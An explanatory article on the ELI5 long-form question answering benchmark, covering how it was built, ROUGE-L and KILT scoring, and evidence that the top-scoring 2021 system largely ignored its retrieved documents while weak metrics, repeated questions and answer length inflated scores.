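# What the ELI5 long-form question answering benchmark showed about human evaluation

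## What was the ELI5 benchmark, and how were answers to it scored?

ELI5 is a collection of about 270,000 questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things and other users write and vote on them. In *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) presented it as the first large dataset for long-form question answering, the task of answering an open-ended question with a paragraph or more, usually after retrieving documents about it. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built the system that topped the public leaderboard, then argued that the benchmark's automatic score was a poor measure of answer quality and that human judgments of such answers were also unreliable.

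One question in the set asks how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. The answer that Reddit users liked best is 327 words long. It explains that jellyfish do have a rough nervous system and some innate behaviours, then adds that they have short lives and are more than 95 percent water. The web pages that go with the question describe rings of nerves and primitive nerve cells that sense light and touch. No single phrase in them answers the question, so a system has to find the relevant material and write an explanation from it.

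Systems for this task usually have a retriever, which finds documents for the question, and a generator, which writes an answer from the question and those documents. Evaluators then compare the result with a reference answer (also called the gold answer), which a human wrote for the same question. For ELI5, the reference is a highly voted Reddit post. These references average 130 words, compared with two for answers in TriviaQA, a well-known dataset of trivia questions. A program can check a two-word answer by looking for a match, but a paragraph is much harder to check because most ELI5 questions have several good answers that share little wording.

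### How Fan and colleagues built the set

The ELI5 benchmark uses Reddit threads posted up to July 2018. It includes only questions with at least two more upvotes than downvotes and at least one answer that met the same threshold, which left 272,000 questions. The answer with the highest score became the reference, although 63 percent of the threads had at least one other qualifying answer.

A score of two means only that at least one person other than the author read the post and approved of it. The researchers therefore checked 500 random pairs and judged that 94.5 percent of the reference answers fully addressed the question. This suggests that the answers were relevant, but it is weaker evidence that they were true. Hugging Face, which hosts datasets, cautions on its ELI5 page that the answers represent the opinions of Reddit users and should not be treated as ground truth.

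The researchers first tried Wikipedia as the source of documents, but it covered too few of the topics that come up on the forum. They turned to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept the 100 most relevant pages for each question, leaving out Reddit itself. Those pages came to roughly 200,000 words per question, far more than the models of 2019 could take as input. So a program split the pages into sentences and ranked each one by its TF-IDF similarity to the question, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. It extracted 15 passages, each with a sentence of context on either side, and joined them into a "support document" of about 860 words on average. In the researchers' own check, 65 percent of these support documents contained the full answer and 92 percent contained something relevant.

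If a test question nearly repeats a training question, a model can do well by reproducing an answer it has already seen. To avoid this, Fan and colleagues used TF-IDF again, this time to compute the similarity between every pair of questions. They drew the validation questions (for tuning) and the test questions (for the final score) only from those without a close match. This gave 237,000 questions for training, 10,000 for validation and 25,000 for testing. But TF-IDF compares words, so it can miss questions that ask the same thing in different words, and Krishna and colleagues later found that it had missed many such pairs.

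A later release of the dataset, with threads up to August 2019, has 272,634 questions in the training set alone, which is easy to confuse with the 2019 total. Hugging Face now marks its copy of that release as defunct because Reddit changed its data access terms. Meta's *kilt_tasks*, a repository for a benchmark described below, still had an ELI5 folder in April 2025.

### ROUGE-L

The main automatic score was ROUGE, a family of measures of overlap between a machine's text and a human's. It came from research on summaries. Lin defined it in *ROUGE* in 2004 because human evaluation took so long. Even a simple manual assessment for one annual summarization contest would have taken more than 3,000 hours.

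ROUGE-L, the version that matters here, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the two texts. This is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has $m$ words and the system's answer has $n$, then

$$P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}}{m+n}.$$

$P$ is precision, the share of the answer's words that match the reference. $R$ is recall, the share of the reference's words that the answer covers. F1 combines them and is high only when both are high. Lin's general formula has a weight that can favour recall over precision, but Fan and colleagues reported the balanced F1, which weights the two equally.

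Suppose the reference answer is "jellyfish have nerves but no brain" (six words) and a system answers "jellyfish have no brain" (four words). All four words occur in the reference in that order, so the LCS is 4. Precision is 4/4 = 1, recall is 4/6 ≈ 0.67, and F1 is 8/10 = 0.8.

The longest sequence that the answer "jellyfish have a brain but no nerves" shares with the reference is "jellyfish have but no", again four words, this time out of seven. Precision drops to 0.57, recall stays at 0.67, and F1 is 8/13 ≈ 0.62, even though the answer has the anatomy backwards. "A net of neurons does the work" is a reasonable reply to the question but scores 0 because it shares no word with the reference.

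Word order affects the ROUGE-L score. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5, although the two contain the same words. For texts of several sentences, Lin's procedure compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the answer and pools the matched words. When a question has several reference answers, the basic rule is to score the answer against each and keep the highest score. Papers usually multiply scores by 100, so a ROUGE-L of 22.7 means 0.227.

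Two good summaries of the same text can differ only so much because both have to stick to it, but two good explanations of jellyfish aren't limited in this way. Fan and colleagues knew this and defended ROUGE only as a way to rank related models. They found that ROUGE was not a fair way to compare a system that writes its own sentences with one that copies sentences from the documents.

### Asking people

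They also paid crowdworkers to judge the answers. Workers rated the fluency of one answer at a time on a five-point scale, from "very poorly written" to "easily readable". Researchers can average such ratings for each system and compare the averages, assuming that one person's 4 is about as good as another's. Workers separately judged, yes or no, whether an answer was correct.

In a pairwise comparison, also called an A/B test, the rater sees a question with two answers and picks the better one; some versions allow a tie. The result is a percentage, such as "raters preferred system A in 57 percent of comparisons", and a statistical test gives the probability of a split at least that lopsided if raters had no real preference. Fan and colleagues (2019) collected 1,000 such evaluations, with three raters on each comparison. They told raters to consider readability and accuracy together, so the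 results show an overall preference but not which of the two qualities decided it. Raters preferred the Reddit answer to every model's answer at least 85.5 percent of the time.

### The 2019 scores

To find out how much information the models took from the documents, Fan and colleagues trained each kind of model with and without the support document. A sequence-to-sequence model processes the whole input with one network and generates the answer with another. A language model uses one network to continue a text word by word, here from the question into the answer. The researchers also trained a "multi-task" sequence-to-sequence model on several related exercises at once, such as filling in hidden words.

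| Model | Input | ROUGE-L, full answer | ROUGE-L, last fifth of answer | Nouns predicted correctly (%) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | question | 22.7 | 29.5 | 21.7 | 52.9 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | question + document | 22.8 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 55.1 |
| Language model | question | 23.1 | 21.1 | 31.0 | 42.2 |
| Language model | question + document | 20.5 | 21.3 | 30.9 | 33.9 |
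| Multi-task sequence-to-sequence | question + document | 23.1 | 33.0 | 27.9 | 32.7 |

For the "last fifth" column, the model received the first 80 percent of the reference answer and had to finish it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each next word of the reference.

On full answers, the support documents raised the sequence-to-sequence model's ROUGE-L by 0.1 and lowered the language model's by 2.6. The best system in the study, which had the documents and extra training, only tied with a language model that had just the question. These models are small by later standards and their absolute scores no longer matter, but the pattern still does because the documents were meant to help.

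The results in the other columns are less clear. With documents, the sequence-to-sequence model predicted more nouns correctly and the language model's perplexity fell sharply, so the documents had some effect, but ROUGE-L scores for complete answers did not show a similar improvement. The models may have made little use of the documents when they wrote freely. The support documents may also have contained too little useful information. A program that could see the reference answer when picking sentences reached a ROUGE-L of 40.3 from the full set of web pages, but only 19.9 from the trimmed support documents. Or the answers may have improved in ways that word overlap misses. Fan and colleagues remarked only that the sequence-to-sequence settings showed no large ROUGE differences. They also reported that the multi-task model's attention, the weight it places on each part of its input, was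 spread over relevant parts of both the question and the document.

### KILT

A year later, *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) combined ELI5 with ten other datasets, covering tasks from fact checking to dialogue, and tied them all to one copy of Wikipedia from August 2019 with 5.9 million articles. A research group could then use one document collection for every dataset. For ELI5, this meant returning to Wikipedia, which Fan and colleagues had tried as a source and found insufficient.

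Crowdworkers also chose the right Wikipedia page for each question. They looked at four passages found by existing retrievers and marked those with enough evidence to answer the question. A passage counted if at least two of three workers accepted it. The workers agreed poorly. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.1 for ELI5, against 0.3 for Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches with short answers. The researchers found a page for 1,507 of 3,000 validation questions and 600 of 2,000 test questions, and dropped the rest. The KILT version of ELI5 is therefore a small selection of questions, and its labels for the correct pages are somewhat unreliable.

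KILT scores a system on two things and then combines them. The retrieval score, R-precision, amounts for nearly all ELI5 questions to whether the retriever's top-ranked page is one that the workers accepted. The answer score is ROUGE-L. The combined score, KILT-RL, counts an answer's ROUGE-L only if the top page was right:

$$\text{KILT-RL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{R-precision}_i = 1]\cdot \text{ROUGE-L}_i$$

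An answer about jellyfish that scores 0.25 counts as 0.25 if the retriever ranked an accepted page first, and as 0 otherwise, however good the answer is. Petroni and colleagues wanted systems to back up their output with evidence.

Their first results showed the same oddity as in 2019. BART, a generator with no retriever, scored 20.55 ROUGE-L on the ELI5 test questions. Adding DPR, a retriever that matches questions to passages by learned similarity, lowered the score to 17.41. RAG, which trains the retriever and generator together, scored 14.05. On Natural Questions, adding DPR to BART nearly doubled the share of exactly correct answers, from 21.75 to 41.27 percent. Retrieval also helped on most of the other datasets.

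The combined scores also suggest that finding the right page made almost no difference to an answer's score on ELI5. BART with DPR put an accepted page first for 10.67 percent of the ELI5 questions and had a KILT-RL of 1.9. Dividing 1.9 by 10.67 percent gives an average ROUGE-L of about 18 on those questions, against 17.4 on all questions. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives 55 percent correct answers when the page was right, against 41 percent overall. The ELI5 figure is weak evidence because it rests on only about 64 questions.

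KILT-RL checked that a system ranked a good page first and that its answer resembled the reference, but it could not show whether the answer relied on the page. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence for a prediction could come from a different system and that this would be hard to detect. Krishna and colleagues also pointed out that one could submit an independent retriever and generator and still do well on the combined score.

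## How was the top-scoring system shown to ignore its documents?

Krishna and colleagues entered their system in the KILT version of ELI5, so it had to find its documents in Wikipedia. They separately trained a retriever called C-REALM and a generator called the Routing Transformer. The combined system took first place on the leaderboard in the spring of 2021.

### The retriever

ELI5 has no training questions paired with documents that answer them, because KILT's crowdworkers labelled pages only for the validation and test questions. Since Reddit answers are about as long as Wikipedia paragraphs, the researchers instead trained the retriever to match questions with answers, then used it to match questions with Wikipedia paragraphs. They borrowed the idea from an earlier ELI5 system and scaled it up.

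C-REALM turns any text into a vector, here a list of 128 numbers. To score a question against a text, it takes the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding up the results. Training proceeds in batches of question-answer pairs. In a batch of $n$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the score of question $i$ against answer $j$, so that $s_{ii}$ is a question's score against its own answer. Training then minimises the loss

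$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

The fraction compares the question's score for its own answer with its scores for all the answers in the batch. When the right answer scores much higher than the others, the fraction is close to 1 and the question adds almost nothing to the loss. Researchers call this a contrastive loss because minimizing it moves each question's vector towards its own answer and away from the other answers.

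Suppose a batch has three pairs, and the jellyfish question scores 2 with its own answer and 0 with the answers about shampoo and jet trails. The fraction is $e^2/(e^2+1+1) \approx 0.79$, which adds 0.24 to the loss. If the question scored the same with all three answers, the fraction would be 1/3, which would add 1.10.

Larger batches make the retriever's training task harder. Krishna and colleagues used batches of 12,288 question-answer pairs, so the retriever had to tell each question's answer from 12,287 wrong ones. For a question about jellyfish, a few of those are probably about sea animals or nerves, which are harder to rule out than an answer about shampoo. The earlier system had used batches of 512. The researchers tried several sizes and measured how often the retriever's top-ranked page was one that KILT's crowdworkers had accepted. On the validation questions, this happened 6.8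 percent of the time with batches of 512, 11.5 percent with 1,024 and 13.3 percent with 12,288.

The starting point also mattered. C-REALM began as a copy of REALM, a retriever that other researchers had already trained on news articles. When the team started from a weaker retriever instead, C-REALM put an accepted page first for 9.3 percent of validation questions. Even the best version did so for only about one in eight.

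To answer a new question, the system searches for the seven Wikipedia paragraphs whose vectors have the highest dot products with the question's vector, and passes them to the generator.

### The generator

Seven paragraphs are a lot of text for a model of that period. In a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, every word attends to every other word, so the computation grows with the square of the length. The Routing Transformer reduces this by having each word attend only to its neighbours and to a cluster of words with related content. Roy (2021) reports in the Google Research post *Progress and Challenges in Long-Form Open-Domain Question Answering* that this lowers the computation from $n^2$ to $n^{1.5}$ for a text of length $n$. The generator had 486 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and could take in 8,192 tokens (words or pieces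 of words) at once.

The system was first trained on PG-19, about 28,000 Project Gutenberg books published before 1919. These books contain little about most of what people ask on Reddit. Krishna and colleagues chose them because they are long, averaging 69,000 words, and the team wanted a model that could write at length. Their earlier attempts, which included pretraining on Wikipedia, had produced very short and sometimes incoherent answers.

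They then trained the generator on ELI5. Each example was one string containing the seven passages, the question, and the reference answer, in that order, and the generator learned to predict the answer token by token. Part of the generator's attention covers only nearby text, so they ordered the passages from worst match to best, which put the most promising one closest to the answer.

The retriever stayed fixed during this stage. The researchers also tried training both parts together, but that improved the generator's predictions only when they used the reference answer as the search query, and a system answering a new question doesn't have one.

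The generator assigns a probability to every possible next token, then draws one at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the set larger and the text more varied. Krishna and colleagues reported both settings, and 0.6 gave the higher ROUGE-L.

### The leaderboard result

The table shows the scores on KILT's 600 test questions. T5 and BART are generators with no retriever. Both Routing Transformer rows use $p = 0.6$.

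| System | Accepted page ranked first (%) | ROUGE-L | KILT-RL (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | none | 19.1 | 0.0 |
| BART | none | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| RAG | 11.0 | 14.1 | 1.7 |
| BART + DPR | 10.7 | 17.4 | 1.9 |
| Routing Transformer + REALM | 6.7 | 23.4 | 1.5 |
| Routing Transformer + C-REALM | 10.7 | 23.2 | 2.4 |

The combined score of 2.4 (2.36 before rounding) beat the previous best of 1.9, from BART with DPR. The two systems had a similar total number of parameters, so size did not explain the improvement. A later copy of the leaderboard, HyperAI's *Open Domain Question Answering On Kilt Eli5*, has an entry at 2.62 under the name "somebody".

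C-REALM and DPR ranked an accepted page first equally often, so the C-REALM system's lead over BART with DPR came entirely from the ROUGE-L of its answers. Replacing REALM with C-REALM raised the share of questions with an accepted page ranked first from 6.7 to 10.7 percent, but ROUGE-L fell from 23.4 to 23.2. If the generator were using the passages to build its answers, better passages should have raised the score at least a little.

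### Swapping the documents

Krishna and colleagues tested this directly with a random-document control. They kept the finished system's generator and the questions the same, but at answering time they replaced the seven retrieved passages with paragraphs drawn at random from Wikipedia. They then compared the resulting answers with the ones the system wrote from its retrieved passages.

One validation question asks whether electronics can be protected from solar flares and electromagnetic pulses. With retrieved passages, the system answered that shielding works but is slow and expensive, and added a baffling remark about a remote control. With random passages, it correctly recommended building a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks electric fields, but then complained repeatedly about the cost. The answer with random passages scored 24.8 on ROUGE-L, and the one with retrieved passages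 scored 19.0. Random Wikipedia paragraphs are very unlikely to mention Faraday cages, so the generator had almost certainly learned about them in training.

The average over the validation questions showed much the same pattern as that example. With $p = 0.6$, answers from retrieved passages scored 24.42 on ROUGE-L and answers from random passages scored 24.20. That gap of 0.22 is tiny next to the system's lead of about 6 points over BART with DPR on the same questions. Volunteers who compared the two sets of answers had no clear preference either.

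### Looking for the passages in the answers

A near-tie on ROUGE-L could mean that the generator ignored the passages, or that it used them in ways ROUGE-L misses. For example, an answer could draw on a passage about nerve cells while the Reddit user's answer was about the short lives of jellyfish.

The researchers computed the share of each answer's words that also occurred in the passages C-REALM had retrieved. The share was 52.3 percent for answers written from those passages and 51.2 percent for answers written from random passages, although the generator had never received the retrieved passages in the second case. The shares of matching two-word sequences were 9.0 and 8.5 percent. The top Reddit answers, whose writers did not have the seven retrieved passages either, scored 54.1 percent for single words and 9.1 percent for two-word sequences.

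Most of the 52 percent overlap comes from words such as "the", "of" and "is", which appear in any English paragraph. To see how much, Krishna and colleagues also measured the answers' overlap with random Wikipedia passages, which was 38.8 percent for the answers written from retrieved passages and 38.5 percent for the others. Subtracting these figures leaves only about 13 points of overlap related to the topic, and the two kinds of answer differ by less than one point on that part.

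The question is another source of shared words. An answer to the jellyfish question and the passages retrieved for it will both contain "jellyfish" and "brain", even if the generator didn't use the passages. For a stricter check, the researchers counted only nouns, names and numbers, reduced them to their dictionary forms, and left out any that occurred in the question. Of these words in the answers, 34.4 percent appeared in the retrieved passages when the generator had received those passages, and 31.7 percent when it had received random ones.

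This 2.7-point gap is the largest in any of the checks. In an answer with 40 such words, it means about one extra word from the passages. Krishna and colleagues gave the figures without a margin of error and read them as further evidence that retrieval made very little difference. That seems fair, although nearly all the small differences are in the same direction. The passages also lowered the generator's perplexity on the reference answers slightly, from 18.1 to 17.8. They probably affected the choice of words somewhat, without making the answers noticeably better.

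The last check on the full set was a comparison of individual answers. If the passages improved the answers, answers that shared more words with them should tend to get higher ROUGE-L scores. The Spearman correlation between word overlap and score was 0.09, where 1 means both measures put the answers in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. On its own this is weak evidence, because ROUGE-L is a rough guide to quality and many of the passages were irrelevant.

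### When the retriever had found the right page

C-REALM often failed to find any accepted page, so the generator may have used good passages when it had them without this showing in the averages. To test this, Krishna and colleagues repeated the comparison on the roughly 350 validation questions (about 23 percent) where at least one retrieved passage came from an accepted page.

| Questions | $p$ | ROUGE-L, retrieved passages | ROUGE-L, random passages | Word overlap, retrieved (%) | Word overlap, random (%) |
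|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6 | 24.42 | 24.20 | 52.3 | 51.2 |
| Right page found | 0.6 | 23.74 | 23.91 | 54.4 | 52.5 |
| All | 0.9 | 22.62 | 22.56 | 53.9 | 53.1 |
| Right page found | 0.9 | 22.40 | 22.22 | 54.9 | 54.7 |

Both overlap columns measure overlap with the passages that C-REALM retrieved, whichever passages the generator received.

Answers written from random passages scored slightly higher on this subset with $p = 0.6$ and slightly lower with $p = 0.9$. The correlation between quality and overlap rose only to 0.13. The result therefore held where the documents had the best chance of being useful.

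Retrieving the "right page" doesn't guarantee a useful passage, however. Petroni and colleagues reported that KILT's crowdworkers agreed poorly about which pages contained an answer. KILT also counts a match on the page, not the paragraph, so a paragraph from the jellyfish article might describe how jellyfish reproduce when the question was about something else. Some of these 350 questions probably had no useful passage, and a subset without them might have shown a larger effect.

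### Other systems on the leaderboard

BART with no retriever had also outscored both BART with DPR and RAG on ROUGE-L. RAG's generator started out as BART and writes from each retrieved passage joined to the question, according to *Re2G* (2022). So in both cases, a similar generator scored lower with access to Wikipedia. Krishna and colleagues took this as a sign that their system was not the only one with the problem. The pattern did not show in the combined score, KILT-RL, because BART ranks no pages and so received a zero.

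This comparison is weaker evidence than the control. A system that ignored its documents should score about the same as one without them, but RAG scored more than 6 points below BART. The documents may well have changed its answers without bringing them closer to the reference. Different teams may also have trained their systems differently, and ROUGE-L is sensitive to factors such as answer length. Krishna and colleagues did not have the leaderboard systems' answers, so they could not check them for words borrowed from the documents. They tried a public demo of the earlier ELI5 system and found no sign that it used its documents, but this was an informal check.

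### A swap at answering time only

The generator received retrieved passages throughout its 100,000 training steps on ELI5, and random ones only afterwards. Roy's post instead describes the comparison model as fine-tuned with random passages, but reports the same two scores. The paper is more explicit about the procedure and is probably right.

The control shows that the finished generator hardly needed its passages to write answers of the same measured quality, but it doesn't show whether relevant passages were useful during training. The generator might have learned facts from them and stored these in its parameters. Testing this would require training a second generator on random passages, or on none, and comparing the two. Fan and colleagues did something similar in 2019 when they trained models with and without the support document, but those models were different and much smaller.

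Swapping the passages at answering time is a demanding test of the narrower question. A generator that relied on its passages should have scored lower when it had to explain jellyfish using a passage about a railway station. No real drop occurred. A drop would have been hard to interpret, because irrelevant text can lower the scores of a generator that gains nothing from relevant text.

All of these figures are averages, so the retrieved passages may have improved some answers and worsened others. The generator also samples its words at random, so two answers to the same question would differ even with identical passages. The two answers about solar flares have little in common, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the passages rather than chance. The researchers measured changes in the answers' quality and in their overlap with the passages, which don't fully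 capture whether the answers changed.

The control also doesn't show whether Wikipedia supports the answers' claims. For example, the advice to build a Faraday cage did not come from the passages, but an article on Faraday cages would support it.

It was also unclear whether a larger generator would behave differently. In a Google project called *GPT2 and Retrieval*, with Roy as one of the supervisors, Gagnon-Marchand set out to test the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL on the same questions, using REALM as the retriever. The rationale was that larger models reason better and might therefore use the passages, but the project's description includes no results. *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023) later included the control for newer models, with a condition in which they received documents retrieved for a different question.

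## Why did answers that ignored the documents still score well?

With random passages, the generator scored almost as high as with retrieved ones, and far higher than BART with DPR. In 2021 Krishna and colleagues offered several explanations. Most validation questions resembled training questions, so the generator may have already learned the answers. ROUGE-L gives fairly high scores to text that doesn't answer the question, and long answers scored higher than short ones. Reddit answers also share little with the Wikipedia passages, so the generator had little to gain from using the passages during training. Some of these explanations have much better evidence than others.

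### Repeated questions

Fan and colleagues compared the words of the questions to keep repeats out of the validation and test sets. Krishna and colleagues instead searched for repeats with C-REALM, which compares vectors and can match questions that use different words. For each of 300 validation questions, they found the seven closest training questions. They then asked three crowdworkers to rate each pair as unrelated, on a similar topic, or approximately the same question, and used the majority rating.

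By this measure, 81 percent of the validation questions had at least one paraphrase in the training set, and all of them had at least one training question on a similar topic. Of all the pairs, 39.5 percent were paraphrases and 47.8 percent were only similar in topic. The true share of repeated questions could be higher because the search stopped at seven matches.

The crowdworkers often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters, was 0.29. For example, a training question similar to the one about solar flares asks how an electromagnetic pulse ruins electronics, how people would fix them, and whether protection is possible. One rater could reasonably call that the same question and another a related one. The researchers then checked the ratings by hand, so the 81 percent depends partly on their view of what counts as a paraphrase.

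Krishna and colleagues also ran an automatic classifier, trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora, over the whole validation set. It found a paraphrase for only 43.6 percent of the questions. They noticed that it often missed paraphrases with very different wording, which explains part of the gap.

If the generator did well by remembering answers to repeated questions, its scores should be lower on the other questions.

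| Source of the labels | Paraphrase in training set | Accepted page ranked first (%) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (300 questions) | yes | 14.0 | 24.3 |
| Crowdworkers (300 questions) | no | 5.3 | 24.8 |
| Classifier (about 1,500 questions) | yes | 17.0 | 24.6 |
| Classifier (about 1,500 questions) | no | 10.4 | 24.2 |

Answers to questions without a paraphrase scored 0.5 higher in ROUGE-L when crowdworkers labeled the questions and 0.4 lower when the classifier did. Whether a question had a paraphrase made a clearer difference to the retriever, which makes sense because C-REALM had trained on answers to nearly the same questions. But the crowdworkers labeled only 53 questions as having no paraphrase, so the 5.3 percent for that group amounts to about three questions, and the 0.5 difference in ROUGE-L could easily be chance.

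Repeated questions matter far more on datasets with short answers. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) found that about 30 percent of the test questions in three of these datasets had a paraphrase in the training set. On Natural Questions, BART with no documents answered 67.6 percent of the repeated questions exactly right, but only 0.8 percent of the questions whose answers did not occur in the training set. RAG, which had documents, answered 70.7 percent of the first group and 24.8 percent of the second exactly right.

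ELI5 appears to have more than twice that share of repeats, but scores were almost the same for questions with and without a paraphrase in the training data. The generator may not have relied on memorized answers. Or it may have, but a remembered answer earned few extra points because the reference was another Reddit user's explanation in different words. Even the questions without a paraphrase all had a training question on a similar topic, so a generator could learn about Faraday cages from an answer about microwave ovens and then recommend one for solar flares.

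There is little sign that repeated questions raised the answer scores. They may still have made the documents unnecessary, and Krishna and colleagues called the overlap a major reason why the generator ignored its passages. They did not report the direct test, which would run the random-document control only on questions without a paraphrase in the training set.

They recommended splitting ELI5 again, for example by keeping a whole topic such as sport out of the training set. ELI5-Category, a later and smaller version of the dataset, does this. Hugging Face lists all its validation questions under culture and all its test questions under engineering. A second validation set holds 2,375 questions from the forum's "Repost" category, and a sound system should do about equally well on both validation sets. The dataset's entry in the TensorFlow catalogue describes the new split only as "expected"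 to reduce the overlap.

### What useless answers score

Krishna and colleagues also checked how high a text could score on ROUGE-L without answering the question. They scored the question copied five times and a random answer from the training set, which has the style of a Reddit explanation but the wrong subject. To see what good answers score, they compared the human references for each question with one another. They could make this comparison only on the validation set because KILT hides the references for its test questions.

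| Answer | ROUGE-L, validation | ROUGE-L, test |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| Random training answer | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| Longest answer from the seven closest training questions | 21.1 | 18.5 |
| Longest human reference | 21.2 | hidden |
| Routing Transformer + C-REALM | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Most similar pair of human references | 26.2 | hidden |
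| Best-scoring answer from the seven closest training questions | 28.5 | hidden |

On the validation questions, the random answer did as well as RAG, and the copied question beat both RAG and BART with DPR. On the test questions, the copied question scored slightly below BART with DPR. Roy's claim in a post that both baselines beat both systems is therefore too strong.

Any two long English texts share many words in the same order. Suppose the answer and the reference each have 130 words, the average length of an ELI5 reference. The random answer's score of 16.2 then requires 21 shared words in the same order, because 2 × 21 / 260 ≈ 0.162. Most of these can be words such as "the", "is" and "to". The top system's 24.4 requires about 32 shared words, and the most similar pair of references has about 34, only 13 more than the random answer. KILT also scores each answer against about 12 references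 per question and keeps the highest score, which gives a useless answer several chances to match.

Copying the question raises ROUGE-L because the references repeat some of its nouns. The generator also copied from the question, though less heavily. Of the nouns, names and numbers in its answers, 13.4 percent came from the question, compared with 8.3 percent in the Reddit answers. At the more varied setting, $p = 0.9$, the share fell to 9.1 percent and ROUGE-L fell from 24.4 to 22.6. This is consistent with copying having raised the score, though two settings aren't enough to establish cause.

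The longest human reference scored 3.2 points below the system, although volunteers strongly preferred the references. The comparison is slightly unfair to the references because each had one fewer text to match and because, as Krishna and colleagues pointed out, Reddit users can read earlier answers and may want to add something different. But if good answers to the same question differ on purpose, similarity to one of them is a poor test of quality.

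A real system could not reach the 28.5 at the bottom of the table, because that score comes from using the references to pick the best-matching answer. Some of it reflects overlap between the questions, and some comes from choosing the best of many attempts. Picking the longest of the same answers, which needs no references, scored only 1.1 points more than five copies of the question.

Because ROUGE-L is a weak metric, the near-tie in the random-document control proves little by itself. The case that the generator ignored its passages depends more on the word-overlap checks and the human comparisons.

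### Many good answers, few shared words

For the question about protecting electronics, Krishna and colleagues also printed two answers by Reddit users. The reference answer explains that grounding doesn't help and that the container has to conduct electricity and have no gaps. It suggests soldering the lid onto a paint can. It scored 18.6, below both of the system's answers (19.0 with retrieved passages and 24.8 with random ones). The other, a random training answer about "fast lanes" and "slow lanes", also scored higher than the reference answer, at 19.4.

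The reference answer is the most useful one, but the details that make it useful also keep its score low. It uses the words "paint can" and "soldering", while another knowledgeable person might recommend a metal filing cabinet and use neither. The highest-scoring answer repeats phrases about shielding electronics from solar flares, which are close to the question's wording and likely to appear in several references.

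A question such as "When did the war end?" has one right answer, so a match with the reference is good evidence that an answer is correct. But "What causes traffic?" has many good answers, and people often explain it with an analogy that shares few words with anyone else's. A correct answer can then reliably match the references only on common words and words from the question, which a wrong answer can also contain. More references would help a little, but ELI5 already has about 12 per question.

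### The effect of length

The top system's answers averaged 187 tokens. Answers from the public demo of the earlier BART-based ELI5 system averaged about 59 words. To measure the effect of length, Krishna and colleagues cut their own system's answers short and scored them again. They also repeated each shortened text until it was as long as the original answer.

| Share of answer kept | Tokens kept | ROUGE-L, cut short | ROUGE-L, cut and repeated to full length |
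|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 37 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| 30% | 56 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| 50% | 93 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 100% | 187 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

The first 18 tokens, perhaps one sentence, scored higher than RAG's complete answers on the validation questions. Repeating those tokens ten times added only 0.8 points, so most of the gain from length comes from new words. Most of the gain also comes early, with 3.4 points added between 18 and 37 tokens and only 1.0 between 93 and 187.

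The F1 formula, $2L/(m+n)$ with $L$ for the length of the common subsequence, shows why extra text pays. If $\Delta n$ extra words lengthen the common subsequence by $\Delta L$, the score rises whenever

$$\frac{\Delta L}{\Delta n} > \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

At an F1 of 0.24, only 12 percent of the added words have to match the reference to keep the score from falling. Ordinary filler can match that often until the answer is so long that little of the reference is left to match. Fan and colleagues had already tuned the length of their models' answers on the validation set in 2019 and settled on 200 to 500 words, well above the length of a typical reference.

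Length probably explains part of the system's lead over BART with DPR. If BART with DPR wrote about 60 words per answer, like the demo, it is fairer to compare it with the system's answers cut to 56 tokens. Those scored 22.2, against 18.5 for BART with DPR, a lead of 3.7 points instead of 5.9. This estimate is rough, because the demo is a different system and an answer cut off in the middle differs from one written to be short.

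Krishna and colleagues attributed the long answers to pretraining. Their generator had learned to continue whole books, while BART had learned to fill gaps in short texts. When they trained their generator on Wizard of Wikipedia, a KILT dialogue task with single-sentence replies, it scored below BART and RAG on ROUGE-L. This fits the length explanation, although the tasks differ in other ways.

More recent work has found the opposite effect. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) sorted answers into five groups by length and found that ROUGE-L tended to fall as answers got longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which studied how researchers detect false statements by language models, found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, its threshold for a correct answer, whether or not they were accurate. In one example, the reference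 answer for when *Pride and Prejudice* was written is just "1813", so a correct 12-word sentence containing that date gets an F1 of 2/13, or about 0.15.

The same formula explains both results. Extra words raise the score while they match something in the reference, and a one-word reference has nothing left to match after the first hit. In either case, it is therefore hard to compare scores from systems that write at different lengths. Krishna and colleagues tested only word-overlap scores, but *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) examined a wider set of metrics and also reported spurious correlations with length.

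### References that share little with the documents

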